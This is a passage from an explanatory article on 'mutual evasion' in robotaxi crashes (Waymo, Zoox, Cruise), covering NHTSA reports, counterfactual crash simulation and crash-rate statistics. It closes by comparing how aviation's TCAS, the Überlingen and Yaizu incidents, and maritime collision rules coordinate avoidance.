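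The difference in speed affects how bad the prediction was. With hard braking, a car creeping out at 5 mph can stop in about 30 centimetres, so the software had little reason to be sure it would keep going. A car coming out at 15 mph needs nearly 3 metres, plus the distance it travels while the driver reacts, so expecting it to enter the lane is more reasonable.

The difference between the two reports also affects how to classify the crash. The recall report's creeping car suggests an ordinary failed prediction, in which the driver crept to the edge of the road and waited, giving way normally, and the robotaxi misjudged what they would do. The crash report's "abrupt stop" suggests mutual evasion, in which the driver was moving fast, saw the robotaxi and stopped suddenly at about the same time as the robotaxi took avoiding action.

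Zoox paused all driverless operations after the crash. Two days later it resumed them in areas where speeds stayed below 40 mph, and by 17 April it had updated every vehicle on public roads. It filed the recall, covering 270 vehicles, on 1 May.

### Lane changes in 2026

Some of Waymo's crash reports from 2026 describe similar misunderstandings. In San Francisco in July, a Waymo vehicle followed a car through a junction. The car moved into the right lane and slowed, and the Waymo vehicle moved left to pass. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) records that the car then came back into the Waymo vehicle's lane, and the car's front left side hit the Waymo vehicle's front right side. This looks like a failed prediction, because passing made sense only if the other driver would stay out of the way, but Waymo didn't state what its software had forecast.

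In Atlanta in June, a Waymo vehicle with its right indicator on began to move right just as a slow SUV on its right moved left across two lanes. The Waymo vehicle braked, but the SUV kept coming and they collided, according to a report on Platform Aeronaut. Both vehicles were changing lanes when the conflict began, and neither was evading anything.

A vehicle can also take avoiding action while the other driver carries on. In Phoenix in July, an SUV leaving a parking garage turned left into a Waymo vehicle's lane. The Waymo vehicle braked and moved right, but the SUV kept turning and hit the Waymo vehicle's left rear, according to Platform Aeronaut. In Scottsdale in February, a freeway crash knocked a car across two lanes toward a Waymo vehicle. The Waymo vehicle slowed and moved right, but the car still hit its left side, according to Platform Aeronaut. A driver whose car has just been knocked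 sideways has little or no control over where it goes, so better predictions of human decisions would have helped little.

### Braking that surprised a follower

In April 2024, two motorcyclists ran into the back of Zoox test vehicles within five days of each other. Both vehicles were driving themselves with a safety driver on board. Zoox gave NHTSA a chronology of the crashes.

In Las Vegas on 24 April, the software braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist as a motorcyclist behind the vehicle accelerated, apparently to overtake. In San Francisco on 28 April, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up fast from behind and crossed from the vehicle's left side to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the vehicle.

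Braking can help if a rider is about to cut in front, but it makes things worse if the rider is still behind. Suppose the motorcycle is going 5 metres per second faster than the vehicle. If the vehicle brakes hard for half a second, the difference in speed rises to 9 metres per second, and the rider has much less time to react. The San Francisco vehicle's evasive braking may therefore have caused the collision.

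#### Was it a defect?

Zoox told NHTSA that in its preliminary view neither fault was a defect, because the situations were unlikely and the resulting harm was low. But Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025) reports that the crashes injured motorcyclists, and two crashes in five days are hard to reconcile with a very unlikely situation. Zoox put interim measures in place the day after each crash, so the lack of further crashes after 28 April doesn't show how often the original software would have failed.

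NHTSA opened an investigation on 10 May 2024. Zoox updated its test vehicles in July and its driverless robotaxis in November, and continued to argue its case in meetings with NHTSA. In March 2025 Zoox agreed to a recall, "in light of NHTSA's position". NHTSA closed the investigation the following month, Shepardson reported for Reuters. Because Zoox had already replaced the software, the recall mainly put the fault on the public record.

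Cruise had a similar problem. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed an investigation opened in 2022, covers 7,632 occasions when Cruise vehicles braked hard, for good reasons or bad. NHTSA found that the vehicles had contributed to 10 crashes. In four of them, a *vulnerable road user*, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, was injured. In its recall, Cruise listed three possible causes of unexpected braking:

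- The software mispredicted the path of someone following closely.
- Its sensors became less precise because the follower was so near.
- It reacted wrongly to something ahead.

When nothing ahead requires the vehicle to stop, it can protect the driver behind by not braking, without increasing the risk in front.

#### When the vehicle had good reason to slow down

Most rear-end crashes don't fit this pattern. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, analysed NHTSA's reports from July 2021 to June 2025. Of 1,437 crashes involving cars and other light vehicles, 31% were rear-end crashes, and in 97% of those the other road user ran into the automated vehicle. In the 411 of these crashes where the ADS was engaged, about three-quarters of the automated vehicles were stopped and only about 50 were slowing down. Some of the stopped vehicles may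 have braked sharply a moment earlier, so the number of surprised followers could be higher than 50.

In July 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Las Vegas was slowing for a stop sign with its right indicator on when an SUV came up behind it and began to move right. The SUV's front left side hit the Waymo vehicle's right rear. The SUV then hit a utility pole, travelled backward and struck the now stationary Waymo vehicle again. The SUV driver went to hospital with serious injuries and a passenger with unknown injuries, according to NHTSA crash data reproduced by The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents.

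The data don't show why the SUV moved right. The driver may have noticed late that the Waymo vehicle was slowing and swerved, or may have been trying to pass it on the right. If the driver swerved, it was toward the side the Waymo vehicle was signalling. The Waymo vehicle wasn't evading anything, so this wasn't mutual evasion. An attentive driver should expect a vehicle to slow down for a stop sign.

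In a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a Waymo vehicle also had an ordinary reason to slow down. A Waymo spokesperson quoted in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) said that the vehicle was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit it from behind. Less than a second later, another vehicle hit the motorcyclist and drove away. Even if the Waymo had predicted the motorcyclist's path better, it might not have had a better option, because swerving around the pedestrian or failing to stop would have endangered someone else.

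A vehicle's actions after a collision also matter. In May 2025, an e-scooter rider hit a stopped Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it, and the robotaxi then started to move. It didn't touch the rider, but Zoox subsequently filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) and updated its software again.

### The nearest cases to mutual evasion

A low-speed example of the pavement problem occurred in San Francisco in August 2024. A Waymo vehicle was waiting at a red light on a narrow street when an oncoming car tried to squeeze past. The Waymo vehicle began to reverse to make room, and its front bumper touched the other car's, according to Platform Aeronaut. The two vehicles might have avoided contact if the Waymo vehicle had stayed still.

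The closest match to mutual evasion at higher speed is a crash in Phoenix at 1:35 a.m. one night in July 2025. A Waymo vehicle was in the right lane of a divided road when another car came toward it in the same lane, on the wrong side of the median. According to Waymo's account on Platform Aeronaut, the Waymo braked and steered left, and the other car moved toward it. The Waymo kept braking and steered back to the right, and the other car moved toward it again. Their front right corners collided as the other car was leaving the road.

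The vehicle had some reason to choose the left at first, since it was in the right lane and the lane to its left may have been free. But an oncoming driver who followed Hancock and de Ridder's advice to swerve right would have steered into the vehicle's path.

Changing sides also takes time. A vehicle that steers left at 6 metres per second squared for half a second and then steers right just as hard needs about another 1.2 seconds to return to its original line. By then the other driver may have moved again. This pattern is the "reciprocal dance" that roboticists try to prevent, and it fits Waymo's description well.

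However, the other driver may not have been evading. Someone driving on the wrong side of a divided road in the middle of the night could be drunk, lost or not looking. Waymo's account doesn't describe the driver's condition or intentions, or give times for the movements. The Waymo vehicle made its second move after the other car had moved toward it, so only the first exchange could meet the strict definition of mutual evasion.

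In March 2026, another Waymo vehicle met a wrong-way car, this time on an off-ramp in Daly City, California. The Waymo braked, and the company didn't mention a swerve in its account. The other driver steered right while continuing forward, and the front left corners of the cars touched, according to Platform Aeronaut. The two responses didn't cancel each other out, but the driver didn't have quite enough room to get past.

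The Daly City vehicle's listed speed was 3 mph, and the Phoenix vehicle's was 12 mph. Both vehicles braked before they were hit, and neither report lists an injury. But two crashes can't show that braking alone works better than braking and swerving, particularly when the reports don't give the speeds of the oncoming cars.

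## What can crash reconstruction and crash counts prove?

By combining several kinds of evidence, investigators can often work out details missing from a company's crash report, such as the other car's speed. Damage and resting positions indicate how fast and at what angle the vehicles met. Tyre marks show the path, and their length gives a minimum speed. A car that skids for 20 metres on a dry road before stopping was doing about 40 mph when the skid began. This evidence doesn't show when the driver noticed the danger.

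Electronic records are better for timing. An *event data recorder*, which most modern cars have, saves a few seconds of data when it senses a crash. An automated vehicle also logs data from its sensors, including data on the other party.

| Evidence | What it shows about the automated vehicle | What it shows about the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Tyre marks, damage, resting positions | Path and approximate speed | The same for a driver, much less for a pedestrian |
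| Event data recorder | Speed and braking, sometimes steering | The same, if their car has one |
| Sensor log | Movements, and possibly what the software predicted and planned | Position and speed while in view |
| Video | Movements and surroundings | Movements, brake lights, perhaps where they were looking |

Many recorders in US cars take readings only twice a second, which is too coarse to identify mutual evasion. In the earlier head-on example, the human began to swerve 0.75 seconds after the automated vehicle did. If both cars had only such recorders, the data could put the gap anywhere from about 0.25 to 1.25 seconds. The human needed at least 1.1 seconds to respond to the vehicle's swerve, which falls within that range, so investigators couldn't tell whether the human was responding to it. They could tell from a good sensor log, because it records both cars' movements on one clock.

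The log still doesn't show what the person intended. Asking them may not help either, since of the 21 drivers in the hill experiment who said which way they had swerved, only two were right.

Crash studies can reach very different results depending on the quality of their evidence. Johnson and colleagues mention two studies of real crashes, one of which found evasive action in 32% of cases and the other in 100%. They think the difference most likely comes from how detailed the data were. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) point out in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that police reports and later investigations lack detail about how people moved before a crash. Recordings from instrumented cars support the higher figure, at least for rear-end conflicts, where drivers took evasive action in the great majority of crashes and near crashes.

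Mutual evasion could be possible in anywhere from about a tenth of two-car crashes to all of them. If each driver takes evasive action in 32% of crashes, independently of the other, both act in about 10%, and if drivers always act, the share is 100%.

### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents, has video from a school surveillance camera and from the vehicle. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the vehicle had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left. Five cars were queuing in the opposite direction. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the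 large SUV in front.

The Waymo vehicle was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, and the right side of its front hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the vehicle had slowed to less than 6 mph before contact and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

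The second figure comes from a *counterfactual simulation*, which reruns a reconstructed crash with one thing changed, in this case the driver. An analyst goes through these steps:

1. Reconstruct both parties' paths and speeds.
2. Choose the moment when the danger became visible. Here, that is when the girl began to emerge from behind the SUV.
3. Put a different driver in the vehicle, starting from the same position and at the same speed.
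4. Use a model of human behaviour to work out when this driver would respond, and how.
5. Move the other party, usually along the path they actually took.
6. Calculate whether the two would touch, how fast, and how serious the injury would probably be.

Waymo's statement gives only the result, but arithmetic shows how much that result depends on the fourth step. If the vehicle and the simulated human both brake at 8 metres per second squared, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.2 metres and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.2. The simulated human therefore starts braking 2 metres, or about a quarter of a second, later than the vehicle did. Reacting a tenth of a second sooner would lower the human's impact speed to about 12 mph, and reacting a tenth of a second later would raise it to about 16 mph.

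#### Waymo's attentive human

Waymo didn't name the model in its statement, but the description fits one called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". Kusano and colleagues describe how the company uses it to test its software before release. The model's response time is based on data from people who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began. The simulated driver responds sooner when the danger develops quickly and later when it builds up gradually. Waymo sets the simulated driver to respond faster in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than in those with vehicles.

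Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no real driver performs at NIEON's level all the time, because everyone looks away now and then. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, replacing the driver who had to respond to someone else's surprising move with NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%.

The model also has the benefit of hindsight, which real drivers lack. Waymo simulates it three times, once braking only, once swerving left and once swerving right, and keeps the best outcome. That makes the model a harder standard for the software to beat.

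#### Whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly

In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman objects that this kind of model compares reactions only after the child appears, and leaves out whether a careful driver would already have slowed down near a school at drop-off time. Koopman considers it ordinary for a child there to step out from between stopped cars, and thinks drivers should expect it. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

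The crash figures allow a rough test of this objection. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the vehicle could have stopped from √(17² − 6²), or about 16 mph, in the distance it took to slow from 17 to 6 mph. The first two rows of the table give Waymo's figures. The rest assume that the girl appears at the same distance, that each driver has the same reaction time as before and that both brake at 8 metres per second squared.

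| Driver | Speed on approach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo vehicle | 17 mph | Hits her at under 6 mph |
| Attentive human | 17 mph | Hits her at about 14 mph |
| Waymo vehicle | 15 mph | Stops about 35 cm short |
| Attentive human | 15 mph | Hits her at about 11 mph |
| Attentive human | 10 mph | Stops about 70 cm short |

As Waymo says, the vehicle does much better than the human at the same speed, but a human who had slowed to 10 mph would have done better than the vehicle did. The table probably understates the benefit of a slower approach, because the girl would also have had more time to get clear. She came from the vehicle's left and had almost crossed in front of it when it hit her.

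The speed limit where she was hit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 12 metres earlier. A vehicle leaving that zone at 15 mph could reach 17 mph in that distance with gentle acceleration, so the speed at the crash doesn't show that the vehicle broke the lower limit.

Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, defended the vehicle's speed in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Riggs said that Waymo vehicles follow the limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster collision would have been much worse. Riggs and Koopman can both be right, because they use different standards. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* distinguishes the average driver, the attentive driver and the careful driver who adjusts to the surroundings. Waymo's simulation covers only the attentive driver. To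 simulate the careful driver, analysts would need to know how fast such drivers pass a queue of cars outside a school.

#### What the investigations have found

The NTSB's preliminary findings, published on 3 March 2026, confirm the approach speed but give neither the impact speed nor a probable cause. NHTSA opened its own investigation on 28 January. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency asks whether the vehicle used appropriate caution given the time, the school and the children nearby, a question close to Koopman's. It also plans to examine how the vehicles follow speed limits around schools and what this one did after the impact.

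NHTSA says that the girl ran out from behind one of several double-parked cars, whereas the NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign. The difference matters because double-parked cars outside a school are a stronger sign that children may be getting out. Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion by early December.

### When the other person would have reacted differently

Replaying the girl's recorded path is reasonable because, at the braking rate used above, the vehicle braked for only about 0.6 seconds before it hit her, so she had little time to respond to it. In a mutual evasion, the other person may respond to the vehicle, so a different maneuver could have led them onto a different path.

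If an analyst changes the automated vehicle's maneuver in a reconstruction, the human driver's recorded path remains valid until the driver could have responded to the change. In the head-on example, the human can't react to the vehicle's swerve until 1.15 seconds after the cars come into view, and the cars meet at 1.5 seconds. An analyst who replaces the swerve with braking can keep the human's first move, but the cars then meet at almost 1.9 seconds, so the analyst has to guess what the human would have done for the last 0.7 seconds or so.

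The problem is worse in a longer encounter, such as the wrong-way crash in Phoenix in July 2025, in which the other car moved toward the Waymo vehicle twice. An analyst could simulate that crash with the Waymo vehicle braking in its lane and the other car following its recorded path. The other car would still swing one way and then back, and might still hit the Waymo vehicle. That is a fair test if the other driver was drunk and weaving. But if the driver was reacting to the Waymo vehicle's changes of direction, there would have been none to react to had it braked in its lane, and the simulation could be badly wrong. The analyst would have to know why the driver moved to choose the right simulation.

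A fixed path also determines which maneuver looks correct. Johnson and colleagues describe a 2019 simulator study in which an oncoming car always continued across the participant's lane. A third of the drivers braked and steered left, behind the car, and all of them avoided a crash. Drivers who only braked or who braked and steered right typically crashed. If the oncoming car had turned back into its own lane, steering right could have worked.

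Wang and colleagues likewise describe preset paths for surrounding vehicles as simple but unrealistic. Analysts can instead simulate how a person would respond to the changed maneuver, but then the result also depends on the model of that person. They can at least run several plausible reactions and report the range of results, which is more useful than reporting only one. For example, they might find that braking in lane avoids the crash if the other driver swerves left or right, but not if that driver freezes.

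Waymo's testing leaves out some of these reactions. Kusano and colleagues note that the vehicle's evasive maneuver may bring it into conflict with someone who wasn't part of the original danger, but they don't estimate this risk because that would require predicting how other people behave. Their collision count also excludes impacts that affect only the vehicle's rear, reasoning that the software and the simulated human would have the same outcome. That's doubtful when the software brakes earlier or harder than the human would, since the driver behind then has less time to react. Their separate injury measure does include these impacts.

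Crash statistics can also depend on predictions about other people. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports actual and simulated events together. When a safety driver takes over, a company may simulate what the software would have done without the takeover. It then has to make assumptions about how everyone else would have responded.

Even a perfect simulation of every crash would mislead analysts about which maneuver is best. Suppose a vehicle swerves in 100 emergencies, avoids a crash in 95 and hits someone in five. An analyst who sees only the five crashes may find that braking would have prevented all of them. But braking might also have caused crashes in ten of the other 95 emergencies, which nobody reconstructs because no crash occurred.

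### What crash rates show

Crash totals avoid much of this guesswork because they count what happened over millions of miles. The latest comparison by crash type in a peer-reviewed journal, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and 11 crash types. The largest reduction relative to the human benchmarks was in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

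Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger have since made an independent comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (2026), which they have submitted to a journal, compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same areas, excluding motorways. It also separates striking and struck vehicles in rear-end crashes. The researchers read the companies' accounts of crashes and kept only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police.

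The ratio in the table is Waymo's crash rate divided by the human rate. The 95% confidence interval is the range of ratios that fits the data reasonably well. If the interval includes 1, the difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
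| Side-on or angled | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.23 (0.12–0.45) |
| Head-on | 3 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.45 (0.14–1.38) |
| Hits a vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another vehicle hits it from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |

The overall reduction of 68% is large and statistically clear. Waymo vehicles also seem to have been hit from behind less often than human-driven ones, although the interval for the ratio of the two rates just includes 1. This result is reassuring, because the ratio should be above 1 if sudden braking caused many such crashes. But rear-end crashes of this type fell much less than most other types, and they made up 20% of Waymo's crashes compared with 11% of the human ones. This may be because Waymo vehicles are better at avoiding the crashes they can control, or because their braking causes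 some rear-end crashes that offset part of the reduction.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix of crashes instead of the rate, so the study could include companies that don't publish their mileage. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit others about 12% as often as others hit them (95% interval 5–23%). Jang notes that this ratio could exaggerate the driverless vehicles' advantage if their abrupt braking made others hit them more often. The mileage comparison by Teoh and colleagues makes a large effect of this kind unlikely, at least for Waymo.

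#### Why a lower total can hide more conflicts

Crash types describe how vehicles collided but not why. A mutual evasion can end in a head-on crash, a sideswipe, or one car in a ditch. Suppose that in 100 million miles, human drivers have 406 crashes, four of them from mutual evasion, and automated vehicles have 128, eight of them from mutual evasion. The automated vehicles' total is 68% lower, even though they have twice as many crashes from mutual evasion. The mutual-evasion counts are invented, but they are consistent with the published rates.

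More driving won't quickly solve this. Human drivers in the comparison had a head-on crash about once every 7 million miles. If one in 20 of those crashes involved mutual evasion, such a crash would happen roughly once every 150 million miles. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Human drivers would be expected to have one or two such crashes over that distance, too few to show whether automated vehicles have more or fewer.

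Crash totals are still the right evidence for deciding whether the vehicles reduce harm overall. Waymo reports about 0.01 crashes with serious or worse injuries per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. Mutual evasion could account for a larger share of the remaining crashes without coming close to cancelling that benefit. Injury comparisons do need to adjust for empty vehicles, because nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes had nobody inside. Jang estimates that empty vehicles explain about 42% of the difference in how often crashes cause injury.

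### What NHTSA's crash reports leave out

The report that prompted NHTSA's Santa Monica investigation shows how little these forms record about the last seconds before a crash. In the copy on Platform Aeronaut, Waymo states that the vehicle was going straight in clear weather, a pedestrian emerged from behind an SUV, and the vehicle braked hard. The public version omits the school, the nearby 15 mph zone, and how far away the girl was when she appeared.

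It also lists the vehicle's speed as 6 mph, although the vehicle was traveling at 17 mph before it braked. If companies often enter the speed at impact, researchers who use this field as the speed before the crash will underestimate how hard the vehicles braked.

The written accounts don't reliably fill the gaps. Jang used a language model to classify them and compared the results with the forms' separate data fields. Of 112 crashes in which an airbag went off, the model classified 20 as too minor to report to the police, each time because the account didn't mention the airbag. The company's wording also seemed to influence the model. Of 26 crashes in which the damage indicated that the automated vehicle had hit the other party, the model identified only seven from the text. A researcher looking for mutual evasion in these accounts could have the same problem.

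Since June 2025, NHTSA has required companies to report fewer minor incidents. This makes the reports easier to compare with police data, but it may remove low-speed contacts like the one in San Francisco in 2024, when a Waymo vehicle reversed to make room for a car squeezing past. Those contacts do little harm, but they are some of the clearest evidence of how people and automated vehicles interfere with each other's movements.

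Teoh and colleagues suggest improvements, including standard codes for crash types, a record of who or what was driving just before impact, and mandatory monthly mileage for each location. These changes would make crash rates more reliable and extend them to other companies, but they wouldn't show who moved first or why.

#### Data that would settle the question

To identify mutual evasion, investigators need both parties' positions and speeds for several seconds before a crash, measured at least ten times a second on the same clock. They also need the automated vehicle's predictions, its chosen maneuver and the time of each change of plan. Automated vehicles already collect most of this data, but companies rarely publish it. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser quoted by Axios, has called on Waymo to release its video of the Santa Monica crash.

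Researchers could estimate how often two evasive maneuvers conflict only if companies shared the same data for near misses. They could then compare emergencies that looked alike until the vehicle either swerved or braked in its lane. If people moved into the vehicle's path more often after it swerved, and late enough to have seen the swerve, that would be strong evidence that they were responding to it. If they moved just as often when it braked, the conflict would more likely come from both parties independently choosing the same gap.

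## How do aircraft and ships avoid evading into each other?

The crews of two airliners on a collision course face the same choice as two drivers in one lane, but neither crew has to guess what the other will do. Their onboard computers coordinate by radio which aircraft will climb and which will descend. The US has required this system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), on larger airliners since 1993, and Europe has required it since 2000.

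The FAA, the US aviation regulator, traces work on TCAS to the 1956 collision of two airliners over the Grand Canyon. Engineers first tried designs that needed no cooperation from the other aircraft, but these proved impractical, largely because two aircraft need a reliable link to choose maneuvers that don't conflict.

### How two aircraft agree

TCAS sends out radio signals, and the *transponders* on nearby aircraft reply automatically. It uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's distance, altitude and closing speed, and the time left until closest approach. It first issues a *traffic advisory*, which alerts the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the danger continues, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction such as "climb, climb".

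Usually one aircraft identifies the threat slightly before the other. If that is aircraft A, the exchange with aircraft B works like this:

1. A's computer simulates a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot starts to respond within five seconds. It picks the one that gives more separation, but avoids crossing B's altitude if it can get enough separation without doing so.
2. If it picks a climb, it instructs A's crew to climb and sends B a message that rules out climbing for B. It repeats the message every second.
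3. B's computer checks for such a message before it chooses. It finds one, so it can only pick a downward maneuver, but it decides for itself how steep that should be.

A pilot who responds after five seconds and then climbs at the standard 1,500 feet per minute gains about 220 metres in 36 seconds. If the other pilot descends in the same way, the aircraft end up more than 400 metres apart, although both crews normally get a TCAS instruction to level off before then.

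Sometimes both computers identify the threat at the same moment and choose the same direction. The aircraft whose transponder has the higher address then switches direction. Each address is a unique number, so there are no ties. The rule is arbitrary, but it works because both computers follow it.

#### When an instruction reverses

If the other aircraft does something unexpected, TCAS can strengthen its advisory, for example from "descend" to "increase descent". It can also reverse the advisory, but the version in use in 2002 did so only under strict conditions. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, lists them:

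- The new direction had to promise more separation than the old one, and more than 100 feet.
- The aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.
- At least nine seconds had to have passed since the first advisory.
- At least four seconds had to remain before the predicted collision.

These conditions prevented frequent reversals, which would have reduced crews' trust in the system. According to the FAA, two coordinating aircraft can reverse only once in response to a change in their relative positions. That limit prevents the endless switching that roboticists call a reciprocal dance, but it also means the reversal has to be timed correctly.

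The FAA reports that in safety studies, TCAS cut near mid-air collisions to less than a tenth of the number expected without it, but also caused a few new ones. The benefit depends on pilots responding the way the system was designed for.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo jet and a Tupolev 154 passenger jet were flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany on paths that crossed at right angles. The BFU reconstructed their last minute from the flight recorders, radio recordings and the Tupolev's TCAS computer, which had also stored data from the Boeing.

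| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb, just as the Tupolev's pilot starts a descent |
| 34 | The Boeing's pilot switches off the autopilot and starts to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the instruction to climb, and the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
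| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to increase its descent |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent by radio, but the controller doesn't hear it |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to increase its climb |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

About two seconds before the collision, the Boeing's pilot pushed the controls fully forward, and in the last second the Tupolev's pilot pulled back hard. These maneuvers were compatible but came too late. Only the Boeing's tail fin touched the Tupolev, but all 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

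TCAS had coordinated the aircraft correctly. The Boeing was slightly lower, so having it descend and the Tupolev climb kept their paths from crossing. A simulation by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL showed that the first advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. By the arithmetic above, the Boeing's descent would probably have been enough even if the Tupolev had stayed level.

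#### Why one crew went the wrong way

The Tupolev's crew had already committed to descending when the TCAS advisory to climb arrived. The BFU believes they would have obeyed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first. Their manual prohibited maneuvers against an advisory, but also described air traffic control as the most important protection against a collision. They had trained on TCAS in a classroom and in a parked aircraft, but never in a simulator.

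The crew also didn't take into account that TCAS would be sending the other aircraft the opposite way. "Climb" is one of a pair of coordinated instructions, and the other crew is already following its instruction to descend. A pilot who thinks of "climb" as advice about one aircraft may consider a descent just as good.

The controller had even less information. TCAS didn't send its advisories to the controller's screen, and the radar updated only every 12 seconds, so the Boeing's descent didn't show until eight seconds before the collision. By then the controller was dealing with a third aircraft at another desk. A colleague was resting, which management had tolerated for years, and maintenance work had disabled the main phone lines and the visual collision warning. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but couldn't get through by phone.

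TCAS didn't reverse its advisories, because the aircraft were descending at almost the same rate. They stayed within about 100 feet of each other in altitude, so they never met the second condition for a reversal. EUROCONTROL had developed a change for such cases before the accident, and its simulation showed that the new software would have issued a reversal, though the Boeing's crew would still have had to follow it.

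### The warning from Japan

Something very similar had happened 17 months earlier, on 31 January 2001. A Japan Airlines Boeing 747 was climbing through the altitude of a DC-10 from the same airline, near the city of Yaizu. *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), in EUROCONTROL's ACAS II Bulletin, describes how a controller who had mixed up the two flights told the 747 to descend at the same moment as TCAS instructed it to climb.

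The 747's captain could see the DC-10 and judged that descending would avoid it. The DC-10's crew also descended, following their advisory. After 15 seconds the DC-10 received an instruction to descend faster, and after 31 seconds the 747 received one to climb faster, but both aircraft kept descending.

About 36 seconds after the first advisories, the DC-10's pilots pulled up, the 747's crew steepened their descent, and the 747 passed underneath. The ACAS II Bulletin puts the vertical gap at 130 feet, while Fullbrook (2002) reported that the aircraft came within 33 feet of each other. The sudden maneuver injured 100 people on the 747, nine of them seriously. The two aircraft were carrying 677 people in total.

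Good visibility may have made the mistake more likely. Investigators found that pilots at that height and speed can't judge another aircraft's movement correctly until the aircraft is very close. If the 747's crew had followed their advisory, the plane would have been at about 37,800 feet when the DC-10 passed below.

### What changed afterwards

Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission completed its report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after Überlingen. The report recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, state explicitly that pilots must follow resolution advisories, and warn them that doing the opposite is dangerous. The BFU made a similar recommendation that October. ICAO's rules now require pilots to follow an advisory even if a controller tells them to do something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft.

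The software took longer to change. The Japanese aircraft had an older version of TCAS that couldn't reverse its instructions in that situation, and the version at Überlingen could do so only under the conditions above. The next version, 7.1, can recognise when two aircraft in conflict are both climbing or both descending, and reverse the instruction to one of them. The FAA dates the technical standard for version 7.1 to June 2008, six years after the Überlingen collision, and expected the first units to be in service by 2010 or 2011.

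Version 7.1 also replaced a confusing instruction. Pilots who heard "adjust vertical speed, adjust" were supposed to climb or descend more slowly, but some did the opposite. The new instruction, "level off, level off", sometimes requires a bigger change than necessary but is much harder to misunderstand. A successor to TCAS has since been approved, and ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo* set out provisions for it that apply from 3 November 2022.

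### The rules at sea

Ships have relied mainly on a shared convention. The current collision regulations date from 1972 and came into force in 1977, according to the *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs)* (1972). Rule 14, reproduced in *RULE 11*, covers two powered ships that meet head-on or nearly so. Each must turn right (to starboard) so that they pass left side to left side. A crew that isn't sure whether the situation is head-on must assume that it is.

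When two powered ships are crossing, the ship that has the other on its right is supposed to give way, while the second, called the *stand-on* ship, keeps its course and speed. This removes the need to coordinate two maneuvers, but the stand-on crew faces a difficult decision if the other ship doesn't give way.

IMO's *COLREG*, a summary by the UN shipping agency, notes that the stand-on ship may act on its own to avoid a collision once it is clear that the other ship isn't taking proper action. The US Coast Guard (1973) explained that the new rules also require the stand-on ship to act when the other ship is too close.

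At that point the late ship may finally turn too, which could lead to mutual evasion. To reduce this risk, the regulations require the stand-on ship to avoid turning left for a ship on its left, if it can. The ship giving way normally turns right to pass behind the stand-on ship, so if the stand-on ship turned left, both would head toward the same water.

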